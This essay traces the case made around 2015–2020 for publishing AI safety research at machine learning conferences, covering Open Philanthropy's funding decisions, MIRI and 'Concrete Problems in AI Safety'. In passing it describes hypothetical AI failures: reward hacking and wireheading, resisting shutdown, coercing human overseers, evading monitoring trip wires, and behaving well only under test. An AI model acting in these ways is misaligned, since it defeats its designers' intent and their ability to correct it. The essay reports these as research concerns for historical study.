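# The case for publishing AI safety research at machine learning conferences to gain credibility

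## AI risk and machine learning conferences around 2015

Between about 2015 and 2020, many people who feared that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe came to argue that technical work on AI safety should appear at the peer-reviewed conferences where machine learning (ML) researchers present their own results. They believed that papers there would make their fear respectable. This argument, the credibility rationale, is mainly about how a paper affects the reputation of an idea, and only secondarily about what the paper finds. The argument arose because ML researchers win recognition through these conferences, and in 2015 most of the people worried about AI risk were far outside that system.

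Catastrophic risk here means the possibility that advanced AI causes harm on a global scale, up to human extinction. Karnofsky described two such risks in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in 2016, when he led Open Philanthropy (the largest early funder of efforts to build up the AI safety field, since renamed Coefficient Giving). The first was misuse, in which terrorists or an authoritarian government get hold of technologies that AI has made possible. The second was accident. DeepMind had built a program that learned Atari games by maximizing its score. A far more capable system of the same kind, operating outside a video game, might find that the surest way to get a high score was to tamper with the sensor that reports the score, and then to stop anyone from switching it off or repairing it. The system could do this without malice, because it would be following what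 its programmers wrote rather than what they meant. Karnofsky did not think such a catastrophe very likely, and he said that the risks did not apply to the AI systems of the time. But he gave at least a 10% chance that AI would bring about a change on the scale of the industrial revolution within twenty years.

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep present and future AI systems from causing unintended harm. Alignment is the part of it that addresses the problem in the Atari example, how to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend.

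### How machine learning papers earn recognition

In machine learning, as in much of computer science, the most prestigious venues are annual conferences, whereas in most sciences they are journals. The main conferences are NeurIPS (known as NIPS until 2018), ICML and ICLR, which began in 2013. Authors submit a complete paper by a fixed deadline, and several other researchers review and score it. At NIPS and ICML in this period, reviewers did not see the authors' names. Authors may respond to the criticisms before senior reviewers and the programme chairs decide whether to accept the paper. The process takes a few months, while a journal may take more than a year.

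The IEEE Signal Processing Society reported that NIPS 2015 received 1,838 submissions and that 1,524 reviewers wrote 10,625 reviews, nearly six per paper. The conference accepted 403 papers, about 22%. Attendance almost doubled in a year to nearly 4,000 (Krakovna, 2015, *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*), so most attendees had no paper there.

Because accepted papers are scarce, they have value outside the conference. Professors look for them when choosing PhD students, as do grant panels and hiring committees at universities and industry labs. A young researcher who spends a year on a subject that reviewers find unserious therefore risks missing out on a PhD place, a job or a grant, as well as having the paper rejected.

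Researchers can also post a paper publicly as a preprint, usually on the arXiv server, before peer review or without it. Anyone can read and cite it within days. Because ML researchers post so much of their work this way, conferences serve less to make papers available than to certify that independent reviewers with relevant expertise read them and thought them good enough.

### The people who worried about catastrophe

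In 2014 and 2015 only a handful of organisations worked on catastrophic risk from AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, did mathematical work on how a very capable AI system could reason reliably and keep to human goals. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had written about the danger since the early 2000s, mostly online. The Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, whose founding director was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied all threats to humanity's long-term survival. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), about machines that far exceed human intelligence and the difficulty of controlling them, did more than anything else to bring the subject to general readers. It was a New York Times bestseller, according to the Future of Life Institute (2017), a charity that the physicist Max Tegmark and others started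 in 2014.

None of this was ML research, and few of these people had done any. Karnofsky saw "fairly little intersection" between the staff of the risk organisations and people with substantial experience in mainstream AI. He wanted leading AI researchers to take the lead on the problem, but he thought their field gave them little cultural or institutional incentive to work on it. In a conversation that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*, Dario Amodei, an ML researcher who had just moved from Google to OpenAI, told Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute that Bostrom and Yudkowsky came from outside the field. He had found their work thought-provoking, but he thought a researcher who wanted to know how ML systems go wrong should, for now, stick to the kinds of systems that people had built.

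The best-known put-down of worries about AI risk came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he became chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview that Robohub (2015) reposted on 27 February 2015, Ng said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Fortune (2016) reported that he repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference on 9 March 2016 and said that other people were welcome to start committees on the question so long as he did not have to join one.

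Ng's Mars line contained a serious argument about timing, although people remember it as mockery, which it partly was. He allowed that dangerous AI might arrive in hundreds or thousands of years, but he saw no way to work on it productively so far in advance. To show how distant it was, he pointed to translation programs, which had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world and still translated far worse than people who had read a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need different algorithms, and in the meantime he worried more about jobs. His argument is weaker as a reply to the accident scenario, because he was talking about software that turns evil or becomes conscious, and a system can tamper with its own score without doing either.

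Andrew Ng was at least willing to discuss AI risk. *NIPS 2015*, a programme from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, lists him on a panel about long-term research priorities with Nick Bostrom and Yann LeCun, who headed AI research at Facebook. The panel met after dinner at a symposium attached to the main conference. Organisers invite the speakers at a symposium, so the subject had reached the conference without going through peer review.

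Some speakers at government events showed a similar reluctance to discuss long-term issues. The Open Legal Blog Archive's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group* (2016) lists four public workshops between 24 May and 7 July 2016. One, in Pittsburgh, was about safety and control, while the title of another, in New York, limited it to the near term. Conn, who worked for the Future of Life Institute, watched all four and was struck by how often researchers insisted that talks should cover only short-term issues. Some of the same speakers then described their own work in terms of control and transparency, which she considered also to be long-term problems. This is the impression of someone with a stake in the matter, and she gave no count.

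Early in 2016, Karnofsky and his colleagues asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation and spoke with 25, about three-quarters of whom were tenure-track academics or senior people at private laboratories. They sought out critics but met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. Most of the researchers had never spent much time on the question of AI risk, and tended to be supportive once they heard about it. A few prominent researchers whom Karnofsky suspected of deep scepticism declined to talk, so his sample probably overrepresents supportive researchers. Together with the evidence from Ng and the White House workshops, these conversations suggest that the field had some outspoken sceptics and many people who had not thought about the matter.

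### The 2011 argument over journals

People worried about AI risk were partly responsible for their distance from machine learning researchers. In early 2011, supporters of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), argued publicly over whether it should pursue academic publishing at all.

In *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* (2011), Luke Muehlhauser, who later became the institute's executive director, complained that after ten years it had nothing in an established peer-reviewed journal. He thought journal papers would impress donors, make the institute's views look less "cult-like", spare its researchers from repeatedly answering the same beginners' questions, bring in clever outsiders and attract useful criticism. He had in mind journals like *Minds and Machines*, and added that many donors could tell a journal article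 from a mere conference paper. Machine learning ranks conference papers above journal articles, so his comment is a sign of how little the field figured in the discussion.

He acknowledged that learning to write for journals meant reading hundreds of papers. His example was Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yudkowsky had given the word "volition" his own special meaning. Philosophers already discussed the same idea as "informed desire" and had a large literature on it, and a journal would expect an author to use their vocabulary and cite that literature.

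Yudkowsky was unpersuaded and replied, "Philosophers are not the actual audience." He wanted to reach the general public and competent researchers working on general AI, and he did not want a field in which people earn prestige by writing papers that are hard to read. Muehlhauser answered that those researchers read the journals. Someone writing on the institute's behalf raised a practical obstacle, that only two people there could produce such papers and one of them was busy with a book.

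By April, Muehlhauser (2011) had also made the opposite case in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. He argued that web essays and preprints seemed to have had more influence than the journal versions, that journal papers took a great deal of time and money, that journals were biased against novelty, and that it was easier to work with established academics who had already overcome these obstacles.

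The comments below that post debated the purpose of peer review. One reader reported that a speaker at a sceptics' conference saw no reason to treat unreviewed work any differently from the ramblings of a crank. Another countered with Grigori Perelman, the mathematician whose proof of the Poincaré conjecture first appeared as preprints in 2002 and 2003. This is a good counterexample, but it does not extend to forecasts about machines that do not yet exist, which nobody can check line by line as specialists could check Perelman's proof. A third commenter defended reviewers, arguing that readers who do not know a subject well need some sign that the author has not misrepresented it.

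### Puerto Rico, January 2015

People worried about AI risk and AI researchers finally met at length in San Juan on 2–5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) records who came and what they discussed. The scientific organisers included all three founders of DeepMind, along with Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, co-authors of the standard AI textbook. The institute kept the press out and barred participants from sharing one another's remarks without permission. Much of the programme dealt with jobs, law and the prospects for human-level AI, but one three-hour session covered the intelligence explosion, the idea that a machine able to improve its own design could quickly far surpass human intelligence. Bostrom and Elon Musk spoke at that session, and Yudkowsky then sat on a panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind. Such a panel would have been unlikely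 at an ordinary AI conference that year.

About 80 people attended. Conn (2015) wrote in the institute's year-end newsletter, *2015*, that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety beforehand and that essentially everyone had signed an open letter by the end. Musk promised $10 million for research grants. On 11 January, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed, and the letter eventually drew more than 11,000 signatures. LeCun signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two other leading figures in the revival of neural networks.

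The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), calls for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and to avoid "potential pitfalls". It does not mention extinction, catastrophe or superintelligence. A researcher who thought Bostrom entirely wrong could have signed it in good conscience, so the long list of signatories is evidence of support for safety research in general, but little evidence of belief in catastrophic risk.

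The stronger claims were in an attachment, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), which listed short-term and long-term research questions. Both parts grouped the computer science questions under the same four headings: verification (did the engineers build the system right?), validity (did they build the right system?), security, and control. The shared headings made the long-term worries read as harder versions of problems that engineers already had. Under validity, the short-term example is a robot vacuum cleaner that gets credit for each bit of dirt it picks up, and so dumps its load and cleans the same dirt again. The long-term example is a highly capable system that seizes control of its own reward signal. Under control, the short-term problem is how an automated car should hand over to its driver, and the long-term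 one is a system that resists shutdown because it cannot finish its task if turned off.

Russell and his co-authors wrote that a non-negligible chance of building human-level AI was enough to justify a modest research effort, just as a homeowner buys insurance without expecting a fire. Their argument did not require readers to believe that human-level AI was close. They cited Bostrom's book and at least six of MIRI's own technical reports, and also quoted an earlier panel of AI scientists that had expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion.

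*AI Magazine* later published the letter as a *Letter to the Editor*, and the list of questions appeared in February 2016 as a preprint, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Neither was the kind of paper that NIPS or ICML reviewers evaluate.

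## The credibility argument, premise by premise

People who wanted safety research to appear in machine learning venues seldom argued for it at length. They gave a reason or two, usually while explaining something else, such as why they would fund one organisation and not another. The six premises below are reconstructed from such remarks, mainly those of Karnofsky, his colleague Daniel Dewey and the ML researcher Dan Hendrycks, none of whom wrote out the argument in this form.

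1. Reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe requires more researchers, more money and more official attention.
2. Researchers, money and official attention follow the judgement of ML researchers about which problems are serious.
3. ML researchers give standing mainly for work that passes their own peer review.
4. Some research relevant to catastrophe can pass that review.
5. The standing that such papers earn carries over to the concern about catastrophe.
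6. The gain comes in time to matter and outweighs the costs.

If all six premises hold, some safety research should go to ML venues. The argument does not support sending all of it there, because some useful work may have no chance of being accepted.

Proponents said openly that the field needed more researchers (premise 1) and that some relevant work could pass as ordinary machine learning (premise 4). As funders, they also said they relied on ML researchers' judgement, which is part of premise 2. They mostly took premise 3 for granted. They usually left premise 5, the transfer assumption, unstated, although Hendrycks came close to stating it in 2021. He also stated the part of premise 6 about time, but said little about costs.

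### Karnofsky's plan for building a field

Karnofsky's May 2016 essay described the risks and set out a plan for spending money. He wrote that Open Philanthropy's overarching near-term goal was to increase the number of people thinking about how to reduce the risks, particularly people with strong technical backgrounds. This is called field-building, which means using money and effort to increase the number and quality of people working on a subject. He thought it could be worthwhile even if the early research proved useless.

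Karnofsky believed that a field would be hard to build without concrete problems to work on. He listed technical challenges that researchers could take up straight away, such as designing systems that learn what people value, or that notice when their inputs have changed a lot since training. Solutions might reduce the risk of accidents directly or lead to methods that would. Work on these problems could also build the community that would one day deal with more advanced systems. In June he added a pointer to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a new paper that listed some such problems.

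Karnofsky also thought field-building could backfire. Encouraging a line of research without enough input and support from leading AI and ML researchers could lead people to take all risk-focused research less seriously. Publicity might also lead to premature regulation, and researchers who opposed regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of the risks.

He would have wanted to amend premise 1's mention of official attention. He thought regulating AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, so he was wary of simply getting officials more interested. He wanted them to be better informed, and was interested in supporting institutions that could publish credible analysis of whether governments should act, even if those institutions concluded that governments should do nothing for the foreseeable future.

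The essay does not advise submitting papers to NIPS or ICML. That advice follows only if the reader adds premise 3, that leading researchers respect work that has passed their own review. Karnofsky did say that field-building would work best if the people he funded were doing "good and plausibly useful work".

### How researchers' opinions affected MIRI's funding

The clearest evidence for premise 2 is a funding decision by Open Philanthropy. In 2015 it helped pay for the Future of Life Institute's research grants, for which a panel of experts chose the winners. Karnofsky said his organisation would not have taken part if its own nontechnical staff had had to choose. He wrote that AI and ML researchers were best placed to judge which technical problems looked tractable and which researchers had impressive accomplishments.

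In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its five most noteworthy results from the previous eighteen months. The reviewers were four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Overall they found the work nontrivial but unimpressive, with one exception. The advisers' discussion suggested that an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce about as much in one to three years. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and recommended $500,000 instead.

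The next grant, which Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2017) dates to October 2017, was much larger, at $3.75 million over three years. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017), Open Philanthropy attributed the increase largely to one very favourable review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. The reviewer was an ML researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. On balance, the advisers' opinions still left it sceptical of MIRI's research.

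This is good evidence that one important funder followed the judgement of ML researchers. But the episode fits premise 3 badly, because the reviewer was giving an opinion to a funder and the money did not depend on acceptance by a conference committee. Few people were involved, and all four advisers co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so they had a research agenda of their own when they assessed MIRI's.

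MIRI had warned Open Philanthropy beforehand that the reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. The warning can sound like an excuse, since it could explain any bad review. But if it was true, conference reviewing would have been an even worse test of MIRI's work, because conference reviewers have little time to talk with authors.

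Funding can also give an organization credibility, which complicates premise 2. Open Philanthropy set its grant to MIRI at $500,000 partly because it thought that amount would accurately signal its attitude to the organization. A funder that considers this expects other people to take a grant as a judgement of quality.

### Dewey's assessment of MIRI's research

Daniel Dewey led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety. He had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and been a research associate with MIRI, so he knew the people involved. In 2016 he spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research, and in 2017 he published his view of one part of it, "highly reliable agent design", which aimed to describe in a complete and principled way how an AI system should reason and make decisions. One problem it studied was how a system could reason reliably about another system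 with far more computing power.

As Dewey understood it, the case for this work was that designers without such a description will make many mistakes, and that even minor mistakes in a very capable system are likely to be catastrophic. He agreed that some plausible mistakes would be catastrophic, but he gave only about a 25% chance that the work would apply to early advanced AI systems. He had found no case in which a complete description of this kind had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system.

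He then considered how few AI researchers supported the work. Given both concerns, he had about 20% credence that it would significantly help people build aligned systems, assuming it reached maturity and little other alignment research took place. Finally, he compared it with the alternatives. He most liked training AI systems to reason in ways that people had demonstrated or approved of, and he thought there was about a 75% chance that other research was more promising. That lowered his credence in the mathematical work being very helpful to about 10%, the figure he thought should guide decisions. He put question marks beside the 25% and the 75%.

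Dewey used researchers' reactions partly as evidence of the quality of MIRI's work. He expected good basic science to win some admirers outside MIRI, even if its style was unusual. He thought MIRI's position outside academia and its odd way of writing explained part of researchers' lack of interest. But the reviewers had generally described the papers thoughtfully and accurately, which he would not have expected from people put off by style. Researchers had also taken up other problems MIRI had proposed, including how to design a system that lets people correct it.

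The best counterexample came from Dewey himself. He was fairly sure that MIRI had made a significant advance in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, but few professional philosophers had taken it up. He attributed this to social dynamics and poor communication. He did not apply the same explanation to the work on agent design, because he had no comparable expert opinion in its favour.

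He also used researchers' reactions to predict whether the field would grow. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's current technical grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks. Research that few AI researchers supported would attract fewer such people, even if it was correct. This made him significantly more enthusiastic about funding other technical safety work.

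Convincing a funder that research is good takes less approval than growing a new field. One outstanding reviewer can change a funder's mind about quality, as the October grant later showed, but cannot supply a field with supervisors, students and jobs. Dewey's rough figures suggest that the shortage of supporters lowered his estimate of the work's usefulness by only about five percentage points, so the shortage probably influenced his funding advice more through its effect on the field's growth.

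One argument for funding MIRI's mathematics was that other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it, so money spent on it could make more difference than money spent on something popular. Dewey wanted enough of the work to continue for people to find out if he was wrong. He thought MIRI was about the right size for that, and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

He added that, to be effective for field-building, a research direction should be among the most promising that anyone can think of, and that attractive but unpromising "AI safety" research does not qualify. Anyone using the credibility argument ought to accept this caveat, because without it the argument could justify whatever research conference reviewers like.

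Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, called Dewey's account a decent summary of why MIRI gave priority to the work, but put the danger differently: small mistakes early in the design could leave a system extremely hard to align. He compared them to a choice made in the early 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security holes decades later. He did not expect every flaw to bring disaster. He thought a safety-conscious team would most likely fail by getting stuck, either unable to build the system or able to see that it was misaligned but not knowing how to fix it.

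Soares also thought that basic theory often shows people which tools a problem calls for, citing the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. His reply addressed the merits of the research rather than recruitment, but it still matters for the credibility argument. If safety needs theory that ML researchers do not value, then premise 4 covers only some of the important research, and a field focused on getting papers accepted could neglect the rest. Dewey thought this unlikely, but not so unlikely that he wanted the funding to stop.

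### Other reasons to publish

Apart from respectability, one argument for publishing safety research is that the results are useful. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, the blogger jefftk (2017) reported Amodei's view that safety work should aim to be valuable as ordinary ML research, even to someone who does not care about the long term. Amodei thought this would give researchers regular feedback from experiments and make their work more likely to be useful later.

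He feared that AI systems would become very good at predicting and acting while researchers still had little practice at giving them complicated goals. His group had just published work on this problem. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one, and a model learned to predict their choices, so the system needed human judgments only when its predictions were most uncertain. People who have never heard of Bostrom could still find the method useful.

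Another reason to publish is that expert reviewers catch errors. A small group with shared assumptions especially needs this, and Karnofsky worried that Open Philanthropy was in an "echo chamber". But reviewers also miss errors. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) cited Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, which passed peer review and went unchallenged for years before someone found the flaw. They took this as a reason to start safety research early, so that there is time to discover which ideas fail.

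People can get useful methods and expert review without a conference's approval. A company can use a new training method without telling anyone about it, and a funder can pay experts to check work privately, as Open Philanthropy did. Neither makes AI safety more respectable to researchers who never hear about the work. If ML researchers admired safety papers but still thought talk of extinction was silly, Premise 5 would be false, but the methods would still work and reviewers would still have caught some errors. A safety paper at NIPS is therefore weak evidence that its authors believed the credibility argument, since they could have submitted it for either of the other two reasons.

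### Standing of the author, the topic and the claim

The word "credibility" can obscure what premise 5 assumes, because it can mean three things. A paper may lead readers to think its author does competent work, to accept its topic as fit for serious research, or to think a claim is more likely to be true, in this case the claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

"Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", one of the MIRI papers that Open Philanthropy reviewed, appeared in the proceedings of a 2015 conference on interactive theorem proving. In it, Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar worked with software that checks mathematical proofs. MIRI's wider interest was in how a computer system could reason reliably about computations like its own. Open Philanthropy had trouble finding anyone with the right background to review the paper. The one outside reviewer it found suggested that the work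 was technically impressive and that relatively few computer scientists could have done it.

That is a real gain for the authors, but it did not persuade Open Philanthropy that MIRI's agenda would do much to reduce the risk. There is no reason it should have, because a correct result about proof-checking software does not make it more likely that a future AI system will escape human control.

Researchers' poor reputation can also harm their topic. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of association with MIRI, but it gave no cases or numbers. For the credibility argument to work, researchers' good reputation must improve the standing of their topic and also make their claim more believable.

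The argument needs a stronger version of premise 5 if the goal is to persuade governments than if it is to recruit researchers. A doctoral student can choose a thesis on safety because the topic is respectable, without believing that catastrophe is likely. But an official deciding whether to restrict future AI systems to prevent a catastrophe needs some reason to think they might cause one.

### Hendrycks's version in 2021

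Dan Hendrycks, then at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a much franker account of the strategy in 2021. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which he had co-written for ML researchers, proposed work on making systems withstand unusual events and attacks, monitoring them, aligning them, and improving the security and decision-making of the institutions around them. Its examples included the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. Hendrycks and his colleagues observed that people ask for bridges, not "safe bridges", because they take safety for granted.

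Hendrycks explained the thinking behind the paper in the Alignment Newsletter, whose readers already cared about alignment. He thought the problems needed thousands of researchers, and he wanted more than a third of the ML research community to work on safety. He planned to win them over by offering interesting problems and trying to make work on safer systems "rewarded with prestige", rather than by making philosophical arguments about alignment.

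To avoid putting readers off, he and his co-authors had not used the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which he called a nonstarter for most academics. They had left existential risk (the danger of human extinction or permanent ruin) implicit or called it "permanent catastrophe". That phrase appears in an appendix, in a scale for rating each problem's importance. The appendix also rates how neglected each problem is by the attention it gets at leading ML conferences, which fits the importance premise 3 gives to those venues.

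The two audiences got different reasons for the same research. One research problem in the paper is anomaly detection, in which software flags inputs or behaviour unlike anything it has seen before. The paper compares it to the warning systems that nuclear power plant operators rely on, and mentions its use against malicious users. In the newsletter, Hendrycks called it indispensable for detecting rogue AI systems and engineered microorganisms that could threaten humanity's survival. Another problem is deciding which values AI should pursue. The paper suggests starting with a system that could do well in a philosophy olympiad, while Hendrycks warned in the newsletter that a poor decision could lock in or destroy what is of value.

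Hendrycks (2021) opened *Unsolved ML safety problems*, which introduced the paper to general AI readers, by mentioning that his co-authors included researchers from Google Brain and OpenAI. This used their standing to help the topic. He later wrote that much of the paper's academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. Other technical writing soon discussed it openly. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) has the abbreviation for existential risk in its title and an appendix for researchers new to the subject. It came out as a preprint, so it shows that researchers were willing to write such a paper, but not that conference reviewers would have accepted it.

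Hendrycks came closest to stating premise 5 when he argued that if the ML community did not support reducing existing risks, it would be harder to persuade it to deal with unfamiliar and unprecedented ones. This is plausible but weaker than what the argument needs, because near-term safety work could make later persuasion easier without being enough to achieve it. A researcher could spend ten years making image classifiers harder to fool and still think the extinction argument was nonsense. A paper that leaves out the extinction argument gives that researcher no new reason to accept it, so somebody has to make the case later.

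His plan could also reduce the risk of catastrophe without changing anyone's mind about it. He argued that a larger community would make safety methods cheaper and more widely used, and would produce the many small improvements that a few people worried about extinction could not manage alone. This benefit depends on the community choosing near-term problems whose solutions also work on more advanced systems.

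On premise 6, Hendrycks thought that research solely about AGI would not win over enough of the field "in time". To explain the urgency, the paper cites a report for the US Department of Defense, which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development. He also thought the alignment community would have to stop being territorial and welcome very capable researchers who did not post on its internet forums or subscribe to effective altruism, a movement for doing as much good as possible to which many in the community belonged.

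Hendrycks did not estimate how long prestige would take to draw in thousands of people. The paper itself had been slow to write. He had started gathering ideas for it five years earlier, and after the language model GPT-3 was released in 2020, he needed about a year to work out how the field had changed.

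## Turning worries about catastrophe into publishable problems

Premise 4 of the credibility argument is that some research relevant to catastrophe can pass machine learning review. This was largely untested in early 2016. People had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI for more than a decade, but mostly in essays, mathematical reports and Bostrom's book. Conference reviewers usually want a well-defined problem, a method for solving it and an experiment comparing that method with others.

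In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues set out to supply publishable research problems. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and the others at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor design of a machine learning system. Many of their examples involve reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise its reward, a number that the designers' program calculates.

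### The cleaning robot

The paper's running example is an imaginary robot that cleans an office. Suppose its designers reward it only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because that is quicker and the reward includes no penalty for breaking it. The designers could add one, but then they would also need penalties for damaged walls and shorted sockets. Amodei and colleagues called this the problem of negative side effects. The problem reflects an older fear that a powerful system with a narrow goal would destroy things people value because the goal leaves them out. The paper credits an informal version of the problem to Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, who had written about "low impact" AI in 2012.

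The obvious remedy is to penalize the robot for changing its surroundings. The designers subtract from the reward some measure of the distance, *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀), between the room's current state, *s*ᵢ, and its starting state, *s*₀. But a robot with this penalty would also try to stop people from changing anything, since their changes increase the distance too. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. That fails when standing still is dangerous, as when the robot is carrying something heavy. Each remedy fails in a specific way that a doctoral student could try to fix. The paper also proposes a first experiment, in which a system has to move a block past a lot of vases, arranged differently each time, without being told to avoid them.

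The second problem is reward hacking. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one that earns reward for cleaning can make messes to clean up. In the extreme form, which people worried about AI had long called wireheading, a system takes control of whatever computes its reward, as in Karnofsky's Atari example. Amodei and colleagues added that if a human supplies the reward, the system has an incentive "to coerce or harm them". This remark, at the end of a list of technical causes, is about as close as the paper comes to describing an AI system that attacks people.

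"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that failures in very different systems have common causes. A sceptical reviewer could otherwise dismiss them as blunders by individual designers, each with its own fix, and no subject for research. One common cause is that a measure can stop tracking the designers' goal once a system pursues the measure itself. A cleaning robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, but if the designers reward it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. If the causes are general, general methods might deal with them, and researchers can write papers about those methods.

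The third problem, scalable oversight, arises because good supervision takes a lot of time. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but put aside stray phones. Its owner could judge the work well by inspecting the office for a few hours, but cannot do that for every training example, so the robot has to learn mostly from signals that are quick to check, such as visible dirt. People worried about advanced AI had in mind a harder version of the problem, in which human values are too complicated to write down and nobody can properly check the work of a system more capable than they are. The paper's main proposal drew heavily on an informal essay that Paul Christiano, one of the authors, had posted online.

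The other two problems are safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift. A robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Habits that worked on a factory floor may also do harm in an office, where a robot that has never seen a pet might try to wash one with soap. The two problems correspond loosely to the fears that a powerful system's first serious mistake could be irreversible, and that a system could behave well in tests and badly afterwards. But machine learning researchers had already studied both. Amodei and colleagues thought safe exploration was arguably the most studied of the five problems, and for distributional shift they drew on long-standing work in statistics and econometrics. They found much less earlier research on side effects and reward hacking, the two problems that most directly restate worries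 about advanced AI.

The list of five problems omits some older worries, including an intelligence explosion. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" briefly raises the possibility that a system might hide its intentions, in a discussion of "trip wires", weaknesses that researchers plant so that they can stop any system that exploits them. It warns that a sufficiently capable system might recognize a trip wire and do something harmful but less obvious.

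### How the paper and its sponsors treated extreme scenarios

Amodei and colleagues cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* but did not base their argument on it. They wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so could lead to speculative discussions that lack precision. They based their argument on three trends they could already see, which were more use of reinforcement learning, more complicated environments and more autonomy. They mentioned the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI near the end, under the heading "Futurist Community", and described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own. They said the risk of large accidents was harder to gauge than the risk of small ones, but thought it prudent to develop an approach to safety that would still be relevant as systems became more powerful.

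The companies made a similar case when they announced the paper. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, wrote on Google's research blog that most previous discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and described the five problems as "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) called them "very practical" and acknowledged that many machine learning researchers had wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet. This doubt was a mild form of Andrew Ng's objection about Mars, and the paper answered it by offering five problems that researchers could start working on.

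In a short post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "very excited" about the paper. He recommended it to anyone who wanted to judge whether the risks were tractable or to know what research his organization would most like to fund. He also disclosed that the four authors who advised Open Philanthropy were friends, so his praise is poor evidence of what an independent ML researcher thought. His praise does show that a funder motivated by catastrophic risk was happy with a paper that barely discussed it.

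### An argument about peer review that rests on a preprint

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out as a preprint and never appeared in a conference's proceedings. This poses a problem for the credibility argument. According to premise 3, ML researchers give standing mainly for work that has passed their review, yet this paper gained attention without it. The attention probably came from who its authors were and where they worked. Several already had a reputation in deep learning, and Google and OpenAI both announced the paper. If Armstrong had posted the same five problems on a forum, they would presumably have made less impression.

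A defender of premise 3 could point out that conferences seldom publish research agendas. The paper was meant to give other people problems they could write peer-reviewed papers about, and it ends its discussion of each problem with experiments they could try. This defence is reasonable, but it means the evidence for premise 4 has to come from the papers that followed rather than from the preprint itself.

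Researchers could present such work at workshops, which are small meetings attached to a conference. Workshop organizers choose the speakers and usually review papers less strictly than the main conference does. Workshop papers normally stay out of the proceedings and count for less when universities and companies hire. One workshop series, "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", began at ICML in New York in June 2016, the same week that *Concrete Problems* appeared. It met again at NIPS in Barcelona that December and at ICML in Sydney in August 2017. Jacob Steinhardt, another *Concrete Problems* author, helped organize the first two.

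The workshop organizers asked when people can trust a system that has worked well in the past to keep working well, citing self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants as examples. They wanted research on withstanding attacks and unfamiliar data, noticing when a model has become unreliable, and adapting to new situations. A researcher worried about extinction could present work on distributional shift there alongside one who wanted a better medical device. But the workshops are only weak evidence of what reviewers for the main conference would accept.

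### Learning from human preferences

A stricter test came at NIPS 2017, which published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei. The paper addressed scalable oversight, using the research with pairs of video clips that Amodei had described to jefftk. *Concrete Problems* had suggested training a model to predict the reward from a small number of evaluations and trying the idea on Atari games.

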